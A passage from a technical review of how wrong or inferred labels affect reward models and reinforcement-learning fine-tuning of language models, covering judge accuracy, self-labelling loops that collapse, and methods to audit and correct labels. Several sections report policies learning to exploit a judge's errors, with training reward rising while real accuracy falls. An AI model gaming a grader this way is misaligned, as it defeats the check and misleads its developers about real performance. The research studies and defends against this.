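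The difference in kind is real, but it isn't needed to explain most of the disagreement. The papers measured similar losses and differ more in what they call a serious loss. At an error rate of 10%, reversed rewards lowered scores by less than one point in programming, and wrong keys lowered them by 1.5 points in maths. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped, and Zhu and Kang found one of just over three points with 50% of keys wrong.

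J also fits the results with wrong keys only loosely. When every key was wrong, J should have been negative on every problem, but the model did better on its first attempt than before training. It may have benefited from learning the answer format. When the keys were random numbers, which rarely match any answer, J should have been close to zero, but accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

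Exploitable errors provide much better evidence that the kind of error matters. Gupta and Joshi compiled the figures in the table. The studies used different tasks, so each result is comparable only with the error-free result in its own row.

| Kind of error | Accuracy or score with errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random: flipped rewards for 40% of maths questions | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Systematic: rule rejects right answers in unexpected forms | 51.8 | 54.5 |
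| Exploitable: accepted phrase compatible with right answers | 64.3% | 85.6% |
| Exploitable: accepted phrase linked to a bad habit | 0.6% | 85.6% |

Some wrong answers that a grader consistently accepts do little harm because the policy doesn't learn to produce them. In one reviewed study, incomplete software tests let some wrong programs pass. This raised rewards during training by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2 points.

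The evidence suggests that whether training stalls or collapses depends largely on whether the policy can learn to trigger an error. For errors it cannot trigger, the error rate still determines much of the loss, so the evidence does not support the general claim that the kind of error matters more than the rate.

### How accurate a judge needs to be

Gupta and Joshi report a rough minimum accuracy for developers to aim for. In the *VerifyBench* experiments (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. This leaves a wide gap between 81% and 92%.

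In VerifyBench, a judge compares answers with a reference answer, and exactly half of the 2,000 answers are right. With that balance, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 81% gives a J of 0.62 and 92% gives 0.84. Random errors with a J of 0.62 should only slow learning, but the policy got worse, which suggests that the weaker judges' errors were not random.

The threshold also depends on the material being judged. Qwen3-4B scores 92.0% on VerifyBench but only 72.4% on a harder version made up of cases where leading models disagreed. Plesner and colleagues used the same model to predict whether programs would pass their tests. The policy it trained peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. A larger judge, with 30 billion parameters, produced a policy that peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with real tests. Each judge had only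 one training run, but the comparison shows why a developer cannot assume that a threshold from one task applies to another.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models and mathematical tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters.

Some Qwen models improve on maths benchmarks even when trained with meaningless rewards. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Part of the reason may be that Qwen had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. An experiment on such a model can make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

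### Errors that come in clumps

Most of the experiments flipped each label or reward independently, but errors in inferred labels often share a cause. For example, one misplaced item in a ranked list can make several labels about that item wrong.

Correlated errors make it far more likely that most of the labels about one item are wrong, even if the overall error rate stays the same, as the earlier list of 15 items showed. Labels that are always right or wrong together provide only as much evidence as one label.

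Checkers' errors also cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for effective votes, those eight verdicts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, though some of the correlation may come from the problem's difficulty.

An experiment by Plesner and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that clumped errors are worse than scattered ones. They reversed results at a rate of 10%, either for whole groups of answers or for individual answers. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with whole-group errors and 0.864 with individual errors. A second model showed the same pattern, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

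GRPO's use of group averages helps explain this. If all eight answers to a problem are right and an error reverses all their rewards, the rewards are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If an error reverses only one reward, that right answer falls far below the group average and GRPO makes it less likely. In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, reversing every reward pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction. But Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a problem that pushed the policy the wrong way once would usually push it the right way the next time.

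A wrong label in a fixed dataset stays the same on every training pass. If transitive closure or a predicted ranking places a poor answer too high, the resulting group of wrong labels pushes the model in the same direction each time. When random errors are clustered this way, the tolerance Im and Li calculated should depend on the number of independent judgments rather than the number of labels. They also expect more harm when errors are not independent and fall in the worst places.

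Experiments that flip labels independently may therefore understate the harm from inferred labels, though none of these studies tested persistent clumps of errors directly. A developer with 10,000 labels inferred from 1,000 human answers should compare the dataset with experiments that used about 1,000 labels. Even that comparison is too optimistic if the human answers share a bias, because the errors would then be systematic as well as clumped.

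## When a model's outputs supply its next labels

A fixed dataset of inferred labels contains a fixed set of errors, but some developers repeat the labelling as the model changes. In each round, the model generates outputs, the same model or a related judge labels them, and training on those labels changes the model used in the next round. A wrong label can then affect the outputs and labels of every later round.

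### A sketch of the loop

Let eₜ be the share of labels that are wrong in round t. A simple way to describe how it changes is

eₜ₊₁ = b + a·eₜ

Here b is the new errors each round adds, as a share of all labels, and a is the fraction of the previous round's errors that carries over. If a is below 1, the share of wrong labels settles at b/(1 − a). If a is 1 or more, the share keeps growing until the formula no longer applies, since the share cannot exceed 100%. The table starts from error-free labels and sets b at 5%.

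| Fraction carried over (a) | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 5% | 17% | 31% | 80% | Keeps growing |

After three rounds, a loop that will settle (a = 0.9) and one that never will (a = 1.1) differ by only three percentage points, so a short trial may not tell them apart.

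This is only a sketch, and studies of such loops usually report benchmark scores rather than a or b. To use it, a developer would need to check a random sample of labels against an independent standard in every round. Even with 500 checked labels, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points when the error rate is 10%. To estimate a, the developer could run one round twice from the same model, add a known number of extra errors the second time, and count how many more errors appear in the next round.

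The value of *a* depends on the kind of error. A student model tends to average out scattered mistakes, which keeps *a* low, but it can copy a pattern of mistakes almost completely, which brings *a* close to 1. If the policy can exploit an error, it triggers that error more often each round, and *a* can exceed 1. Both *a* and *b* can change as the policy changes, so an estimate from the first round may not hold in the fifth.

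### Models that label their own answers

Yuan and colleagues introduced an early version of this loop, self-rewarding language models, in 2024. One model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) repeated the process with small versions of Llama-3 and Llama-2, starting from about 3,400 human-annotated examples.

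Models of this size were poor at scoring answers on request, so Wang and colleagues calculated the scores from the models' own probabilities, as IPO does. The preferred answer was the one whose probability training had raised by the largest factor, so anything the model had wrongly learned directly affected the next labels.

The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The "outside labels" came from a separate reward model, supplemented by the correct answers to the training questions.

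| Model and labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, own labels | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3, own labels with CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |
| Llama-2, own labels | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% | – | – | – |
| Llama-2, outside labels | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% | – | – | – |

Llama-3 gained a little in the first round and then lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points. In the sketch, each round adds fewer errors than the last when a is below 1 and more when a is above 1. The growing losses therefore suggest that the errors would not have leveled off, although benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about labels. Llama-2 got worse from the start with its own labels but improved by ten points with outside ones, so it could learn from this procedure when the labels were better.

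Wang and colleagues blame the decline on forced choices between answers of similar quality, which introduce errors that build up over the rounds. They had each model and its predecessor rank the same five answers. The two models agreed on the order of 39% of pairs after the first round of self-labelling and 46% after the second, both below the 50% expected by chance.

Their remedy, CREAM, weights the labels by this agreement. If the current and previous models order 70% of pairs the same way, each label gets a weight of 0.7 in training and its reverse gets 0.3. With CREAM, agreement rose to 73% and then 92%, and accuracy stayed above its starting point for all five rounds. But two successive models can share a bias and agree on a wrong order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' rankings were still right no more than 70% of the time.

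The training loss is no use as a warning here, because it measures how closely the model fits labels inferred from its own outputs and can fall even when those labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss converges, since each round picks the labels that best fit the current model and then fits the model to those labels.

### Labels from a majority vote

When questions have short, definite answers, a model can label them by voting. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer as the label. They gave answers that matched the label a reward of 1 and the rest 0, trained the model with GRPO on 32 of the answers, and repeated the process with the updated model.

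They trained on the test questions, without the answer keys. The table shows accuracy before and after training for three sets of mathematics problems, the hardest of which is AIME, and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
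| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% | – |

At the start of the Qwen model's training on AIME, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. This is because a wrong label still gives most wrong answers the correct reward of 0. Suppose the right answer is 15, the majority label is 12, and the model answers 7. The answer doesn't match the label, so it correctly gets 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The reward is wrong only for answers of 12, which get 1, and answers of 15, which get 0.

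Such hits were common because the model's wrong answers were scattered. On average, its most common answer to a question made up only 16.6% of its attempts. When a label is right, every reward based on it is right, so the overall reward accuracy of 92% implies that about 87% of rewards were right on the questions with wrong labels.

However, 92% is not much higher than a checker would score by giving every answer a zero. The model solved only 12.9% of AIME questions per attempt, so that checker would have been right about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. On a question with a wrong label, every answer that earns a reward is wrong. J is negative there, as it is with a wrong answer key, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

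Accuracy can still rise because the model rarely answered those questions correctly before training, so it can lose little accuracy on them and gain much more on the others. If training only made the model always give its original majority answer, accuracy on AIME would go from 12.9% to 37%, which accounts for most of the rise to 40.2%. But on AMC, a smaller Qwen model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. Its votes, which supply the labels, also became more accurate during training.

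Some of the gains probably have little to do with the labels. On the easiest questions in MATH-500, the smaller Qwen model improved from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its answers shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens (word fragments) to 624. Before training, it had done worse on these questions than on moderately difficult ones, which suggests that it often failed for reasons other than difficulty, such as reaching the 3,072-token limit. On the hardest questions, it improved only from 22.3% to 39.2%. The Qwen results may also reflect earlier exposure to the benchmarks, though the Llama and Mistral models improved on most tests too.

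Training a model on its own outputs works better when the starting model is better. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), majority-vote training of Qwen3-8B gave the best results on every mathematics benchmark when the model had first trained on relevant tasks with a different method.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The sample may happen to favour an answer that is not the model's most common one, or the model's most common answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more answers fixes only the first problem, so a larger vote is not always more accurate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

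### Why longer training collapses

Zuo and colleagues hoped to extend the method to massive datasets. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen3 model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the measured reward kept rising. Training eventually failed at nearly every setting tested for the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per vote and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

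The mathematics shows why the process feeds on itself. Suppose a share p of the model's answers match the majority, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training on one set of votes ran to completion, the share would become

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not it is right. A real training step produces only part of that increase, but the majority answer then has a larger share going into the next vote. As long as the same answer keeps winning and each step raises its odds by a meaningful amount, its share approaches 100%. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% by the tenth step and 99.8% by the fiftieth.

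The formula also explains how rewards can become less accurate even if no more labels go wrong. Most of the early rewards are correct because the model's wrong answers are scattered, but those scattered answers disappear as the model's answers converge. The table shows this for a dataset in which 37% of labels are right throughout.

| On questions with wrong labels: answers matching the label | Right answers | Share of rewards that are right on these questions | Share of all rewards that are right |
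|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 87% | 92% |
| 50% | 2% | 48% | 67% |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 40% |

The measured reward can rise while accuracy falls, because it is the share of answers that match the majority. In one run that Gupta and Joshi attribute to He and colleagues, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the data, while the measured reward kept rising. In another study they review, the policy's accuracy dropped from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose.

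More votes even sped up the collapse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass with eight or fewer. He and colleagues attribute this to the stronger majority signal from a larger sample. The penalty for moving away from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

Other rewards based on a model's own confidence had different weaknesses. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favoured short answers, because each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

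### Why small test sets are safer

Dataset size largely reconciles the early gains with the later collapse. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. In support of this, the model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

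Training on a small set can be stable even when its labels are wrong. In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels were right, yet the model improved on AIME and AMC. Correct labels cannot explain that improvement, so the model may have learned something general, such as how to present an answer, or become more consistent on other problems where it already tended toward the correct answer. A rising score on new questions is therefore not evidence that the labels are accurate.

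Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks individual problems during majority-vote training. Gupta and Joshi report that three models, taken together, lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, even though average accuracy per attempt held steady or improved.

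A model's average accuracy can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems, because training makes it more certain of answers it already usually gives. Suppose a model solves four of ten problems 60% of the time, two of them 20% of the time, and the rest never. Its average accuracy is 28%. If training makes it always give its majority answer, it solves the first four every time and the next two never. Its average rises to 40%, although it can no longer solve two of the problems and hasn't learned to solve any new ones. Once the right answer to a problem no longer appears in the samples, later votes can't select it.

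How soon a loop fails depends heavily on the starting model. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. Larger models did not always last longer, as the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters collapsed earlier than the one with 1.7 billion.

### Judges measured on yesterday's outputs

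With a separate judge, the policy doesn't vote on its own answers, but the outputs being judged still change as the policy changes. The judge mentioned earlier, from a study by Zhou and colleagues, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were more plausible. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge also wrongly rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest.

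A developer who tracks only overall accuracy could miss this change. Suppose the judge always accepts 95% of right answers. If 40% of the policy's answers are right and the judge rejects 68% of the wrong ones, its verdicts are correct 79% of the time. If the policy improves until 80% of its answers are right and the judge then rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, its verdicts are still correct 79% of the time. The judge now misses most of the wrong answers, but its accuracy stays the same because there are fewer of them. Developers should measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, on current outputs.

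Zhou and colleagues compared different generators rather than following one policy through training, so their figures show what could happen in a loop. Gupta and Joshi report one measurement from training itself. They had a weak judge score medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria the judge newly credited as the policy changed, the share it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

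*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with reward models for simulated robots. The researchers trained a reward model and a policy together, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. On a running task, training the original policy for longer between rounds of labelling improved it but made the new policy worse. This is probably because most of the labelled recordings then showed good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. The comparisons came from the true reward with only Bradley–Terry noise, so annotator bias did not cause the problem. A reward model that works for the policy it was trained with may therefore be a poor choice for training a new one from scratch.

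### When repeated rounds do help

A model trained on its own outputs can keep improving if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take many attempts, but checking one only requires confirming that it uses each number once and calculating the result.

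In one experiment, two small Qwen3 models wrote solutions and then judged their own solutions without an answer key. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the judge's mistakes, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true success rate continued to rise, and both models did much better than with a reward based on confidence. In the sketch, this corresponds to a low value of a, because a wrong solution in one round does not make arithmetic harder to check in the next.

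The advantage depended on the model's ability to carry out the check. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version succeeded with only one of them. Even a task that is easy to check in principle can therefore produce bad labels if the judge doesn't follow the procedure.

Running a program against tests or putting a proof through a proof checker removes that weakness because the check doesn't depend on the model. But the check must cover what the developer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so a policy can earn a reward for proving a mistranslated problem.

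Checking an essay, a medical recommendation or a research proposal often takes much the same knowledge as writing it. A model that hasn't learned that a treatment is dangerous may recommend it and then approve the recommendation. More rounds of training on its own labels add no new information about the danger, so correcting the error requires evidence from outside the model.

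## Finding and repairing wrong inferred labels

Outside evidence usually comes from people, and developers can rarely afford much of it. An audit helps developers decide which labels to check, and whether to replace doubtful labels, give them less weight or correct for their errors during training.

### Recording where each label came from

To trace a mistake, a developer needs a record of the judgments behind every label. For a label added by transitive closure, the record should list the human answers in the chain, who gave them, and the number of inference steps. For a judge's label, it should include the judge's version and instructions, the order in which the judge saw the two answers, and its original scores and reasons. For a pseudo-label, it should include the version of the model that made the prediction, its confidence, and the human labels it trained on.

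Developers can search these records by judgment to see how many labels depend on each one. If an annotator turns out to have misread a prompt, the developer can find and recompute every label that depends on that answer. Argilla could confirm the UltraFeedback fault because the dataset still contained GPT-4's written critiques.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting a checker's version and settings. They cite an audit of math answer checkers in which two configurations of the same software disagreed on 49.9% of a set of correct answers written in different forms. Without the settings, readers could not tell which answers such a checker had wrongly rejected.

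### Sampling by route and number of steps

A plain random sample consists mostly of the commonest kind of label. It is better to draw a separate sample for each route and, for transitive closure, for each number of inference steps. The developer can then weight the results by each group's share of the dataset, as in this made-up example:

| Labels | Share of dataset | Share wrong | Contribution to overall error rate |
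|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| One inference step | 25% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Two or more steps | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |

The overall error rate is 8%, and 5% of the labels contain 25% of the errors. A simple random sample of 400 labels would include only about 20 from that group.

People should then compare the sampled pairs afresh, without seeing the existing labels, because suggestions can sway them. Their answers will contain mistakes too. If people are wrong at rate h, the inferred labels are wrong at rate e and the two kinds of error are independent, they will disagree on a share d = e + h − 2eh of pairs. The error rate of the inferred labels is therefore

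e = (d − h) / (1 − 2h)

If people are wrong 6% of the time and disagree with the inferred labels 14.8% of the time, then 10% of the inferred labels are wrong. This estimate is too low if people share the judge's bias.

When auditors correct labels as well as count errors, a second person should check each correction. Zhu and Kang did this with their 600 database questions. One researcher proposed each correction, another verified it independently, and a third helped settle the only two disagreements.

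### How many labels to check

To estimate an error rate e to within a margin m with 95% confidence, the developer needs about this many independent labels:

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / m²

If the error rate is 10%, estimating it to within three percentage points requires people to check 384 labels. A margin of five points requires 138 labels, and a margin of one point requires about 3,460. These figures assume that the human checks are always right. If people are wrong 6% of the time, the three-point margin requires about 700 labels.

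Labels that share a judgment provide less information than independent labels. By the formula for effective votes, a sample must be eight times as large when labels come in groups of 15 with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, so checking whole groups would take about 3,070 labels from 205 groups.

Checking one label from each of 384 groups takes much less work, and the provenance records make it possible. If the groups differ in size, larger ones should have a proportionally higher chance of selection.

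A small sample can reveal a serious problem. Zhu and Kang's check of 20 answers did, though it overstated the share of answers at fault. Finding no errors in 100 labels is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a 10% error rate, the developer needs about 430 independent labels before the repair and 430 after it.

Auditors who use their findings to improve a judge's instructions need a new sample to test the result. Zhu and Kang read 100 of their judge's verdicts, added the error patterns they found to its instructions, and then checked 100 new verdicts.

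### Counting contradictions and cycles

Cycles can reveal errors without new human labels, provided the data already includes human labels for comparisons whose order the procedure could have inferred. SeqRank and LiRE never collect such labels, so a developer who uses either method should set aside part of the labeling budget for them.

If a true order exists and each answer is wrong independently with probability p, three items form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). About 9% of triples should therefore be cycles when 10% of answers are wrong, and 16% when 20% are wrong. Eight responses to a prompt form 56 triples, so an error rate of 10% should produce about five cycles. If the answers are coin tosses, a quarter of triples should be cycles.

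Counting preference cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, gives a rough estimate of random error. It can miss systematic error, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles. If a dataset has few cycles but its labels still often disagree with new human labels, the errors are probably systematic. The developer can then look for properties that are more common among the wrong labels than the right ones, starting with length, format, position and the model that wrote the answer.

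### Repeating the audit during training

An audit of the original dataset goes out of date as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both of a checker's error rates at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward, since a growing gap can reveal an exploitable error.

A developer can give the judge blank answers, single symbols and stock opening phrases to look for such errors before the policy exploits them. In one study in the review, an AI auditor that hadn't been told the judge's biases flagged all six training runs in which the policy had exploited the judge.

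### Repeating the comparisons that matter most

Once the records show which answers support the most labels, the developer can ask those questions again. When LiRE inserts the best item into a list of 15, a mistake in the first answer causes the most wrong labels, eight. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, 5% of the item's labels are wrong on average. Asking a second person the first question, and a third person if those two disagree, takes an average of 1.1 extra answers and lowers that share to 2.7%. Doing the same for the last question lowers it only to 4.7%.

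However, people make more mistakes when two items are similar, as they usually are at the end of a search. If the first answer had a 1% chance of being wrong and the last had a 20% chance, repeating the last question would prevent slightly more wrong labels. The choice of which question to repeat should therefore depend on the number of labels its answer affects multiplied by the chance that the answer is wrong. A different person should answer the repeated question, since the same person may make the same mistake again.

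Limiting list length also reduces the number of wrong labels a single mistake can produce. However, it doesn't make the average label about the best item more accurate, and it yields fewer labels per answer.

Developers can also give less weight to labels that took more inference steps. Longer chains are not always less reliable, so basing the weights on the audit's error rates is safer than using the number of steps alone. For random errors at rate e, a label's weight can be (1 − 2e)², which matches the signal lost to random flips. In the made-up dataset above, direct labels would get a weight of 0.81 and labels with two or more steps would get 0.04, so the developer might as well drop the latter. Labels that depend on the same judgment should also each get less weight. In a group of 15 with a correlation of 0.5, each label would count for an eighth of its normal weight.

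### Weighting annotators by reliability

When many people have compared the same items, their answers can show who is careless. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a method called BBQ that gives each annotator a quality score q between 0 and 1. It assumes that the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability q and otherwise guesses:

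P(annotator prefers A to B) = q × P(A beats B) + (1 − q)/2

BBQ starts with rough scores for the items and annotators. It weights each answer by the calculated chance that the annotator was judging rather than guessing, then updates all the scores and repeats. For example, if the current scores give A a 90% chance of beating B, an answer of B gets a weight of 0.64 from an annotator with a q of 0.9, but only 0.08 from an annotator with a q of 0.3.

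Aczel and colleagues tested this on comparisons of 28 image-compression models. Some of the comparisons came from annotators who had passed tests of their eyesight and screen quality. They repeatedly sampled annotators and counted how often each method identified the best model.

| Annotators | Equal weights | BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Screened only | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Unscreened only | 23.6% | 61.4% |
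| Everyone | 75.3% | 99.3% |

BBQ helped a lot with unreliable annotators and negligibly with good ones. It barely changed the accuracy of the full ranking, even in the unscreened group. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, which sells evaluations of this kind and paid for the data collection.

BBQ measures agreement with the consensus rather than accuracy, so an expert who correctly disagrees with everyone else will get a low score, as will someone with unusual tastes. It also needs several annotators who have each given enough answers, so it cannot help when a single AI judge supplied all the labels.

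### Making training less trusting

A robust loss makes training allow for wrong labels without identifying them. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to rankings. They start from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best item from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. If L(ranking) is the standard training loss for a given ranking, their robust loss is

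(1 − ρ) × L(recorded ranking) + ρ × L(worst-case ranking)

The worst-case ranking is the one to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. The developer chooses ρ, a number between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst case is always the reverse of the model's own ranking, so there is no need to check all 24 possible rankings of four responses.

With only two responses and ρ at 0.05, training stops widening the gap between them once the model gives the recorded winner a 95% chance of winning. The loss therefore limits how confident the model becomes in labels it agrees with. But if the model disagrees with the label's ranking, the recorded ranking is the worst case, and the label keeps its full influence. This preserves the influence of correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet, but it doesn't filter out wrong ones.

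Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback rankings of four responses and measured how well its rankings matched correct ones. In the table, 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Training rankings | Standard loss | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Two closest responses swapped in every ranking | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
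| Lower response moved to the top of every ranking | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With ρ at 0.05, the robust loss undid only a small part of the damage from the worst errors, and with ρ at 0.10 it did more harm than good. Choosing ρ well requires some correct rankings to test on.

The results were more encouraging when a reward model ranked four fresh responses to each prompt during training. GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 23.8% of the time with the standard loss, 24.2% with ρ at 0.02, and 28.9% with ρ at 0.05.

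### CleanRM: estimating an error rate for every label

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can adjust the loss to correct for the errors. Many older methods assume one error rate for the whole dataset. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) uses a small set of clean labels to estimate separate error rates for each response. The method applies to labels that mark a single response as good (1) or bad (0), not to preference pairs.

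For a given response, let μ be the chance that it gets a "bad" label if it is truly good, and ν the chance that it gets a "good" label if it is truly bad. CleanRM converts the recorded label r into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ at 0.1 and ν at 0.3, a "good" label becomes 1.17 and a "bad" label becomes −0.5. These values are correct on average. A truly good response gets 1.17 nine times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, for an average of 1. A truly bad response gets 1.17 three times out of ten and −0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.

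The error rates μ and ν aren't known in advance, so CleanRM uses a small network to predict them from the response. To train this network, Pan and colleagues match the noisy examples, with their estimated labels, to the clean examples. The distance between two examples is small when their responses have similar content and similar labels. Optimal transport finds the matching with the smallest total distance, and training adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce that total further. The clean examples must therefore include every kind of response on which the judge makes mistakes.

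The reward model then trains with a corrected loss. If L(1) and L(0) are its ordinary losses for the labels "good" and "bad", the corrected versions are

- for a recorded "good": [(1 − ν)L(1) − μL(0)] / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a recorded "bad": [(1 − μ)L(0) − νL(1)] / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ and ν are right, the average corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. The correction divides by J, calculated here for a single response, so small errors in μ and ν cause large errors in the corrected loss when J is close to zero.

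In three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted the labels less accurately than always guessing their average would.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
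| One error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 rival methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate rates for each response accounted for much of the gain. CleanRM also led to safer policies. Qwen3-8B trained with the reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF scored 0.665 on the safety benchmark HarmBench without correction and 0.794 with CleanRM. Some competing methods had a lower average absolute error, another measure of the reward model's accuracy.

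The errors in these tests were artificial. Pan and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the clean labels and used its predictions to set each label's chance of being flipped. A real judge's errors may depend on properties that are harder to learn from a few clean labels. CleanRM also requires μ + ν to be below 1 for every response. If a judge approves every answer that contains a table, ν is 1 for those answers and J is zero or less. The judge's labels then contain no information about which of these answers are good, so the developer has to get new labels for them.

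### Correcting a biased judge with some human labels

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects for a judge's errors without estimating an error rate for each label. The judge labels a large set of pairs and a smaller set that people have also labelled. The method uses the smaller set to measure how far the judge's labels distort training, then subtracts that distortion.

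Their adaptation of DPO, called DDPO, minimises

average of L(AI label) − average of w × [L(AI label) − L(human label)]

The first average covers the AI-labelled pairs and the second covers the human-labelled ones. L is the ordinary DPO loss. The weight w is the probability that the two responses appear in the AI-labelled data divided by the probability that they appear in the human-labelled data. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same data, w is 1.

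For example, if the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs and people prefer it in only 55%, the second average offsets the 15-point difference. The judge's errors don't have to be random, but the human-labelled pairs have to represent the rest of the data. With this correction, each human-labelled pair that the judge got wrong also pushes the model to widen the gap between the two answers' scores without limit, so a flexible model could memorise these pairs if training runs too long.

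Each human label has more effect when the judge agrees with people more often. Xia and colleagues bound how far the policy falls short of the best possible one. In part of that bound, n human labels have the same effect as n divided by the judge's rate of disagreement with people. If the judge disagrees 10% of the time, 1,000 human labels have the same effect in that part of the bound as 10,000.

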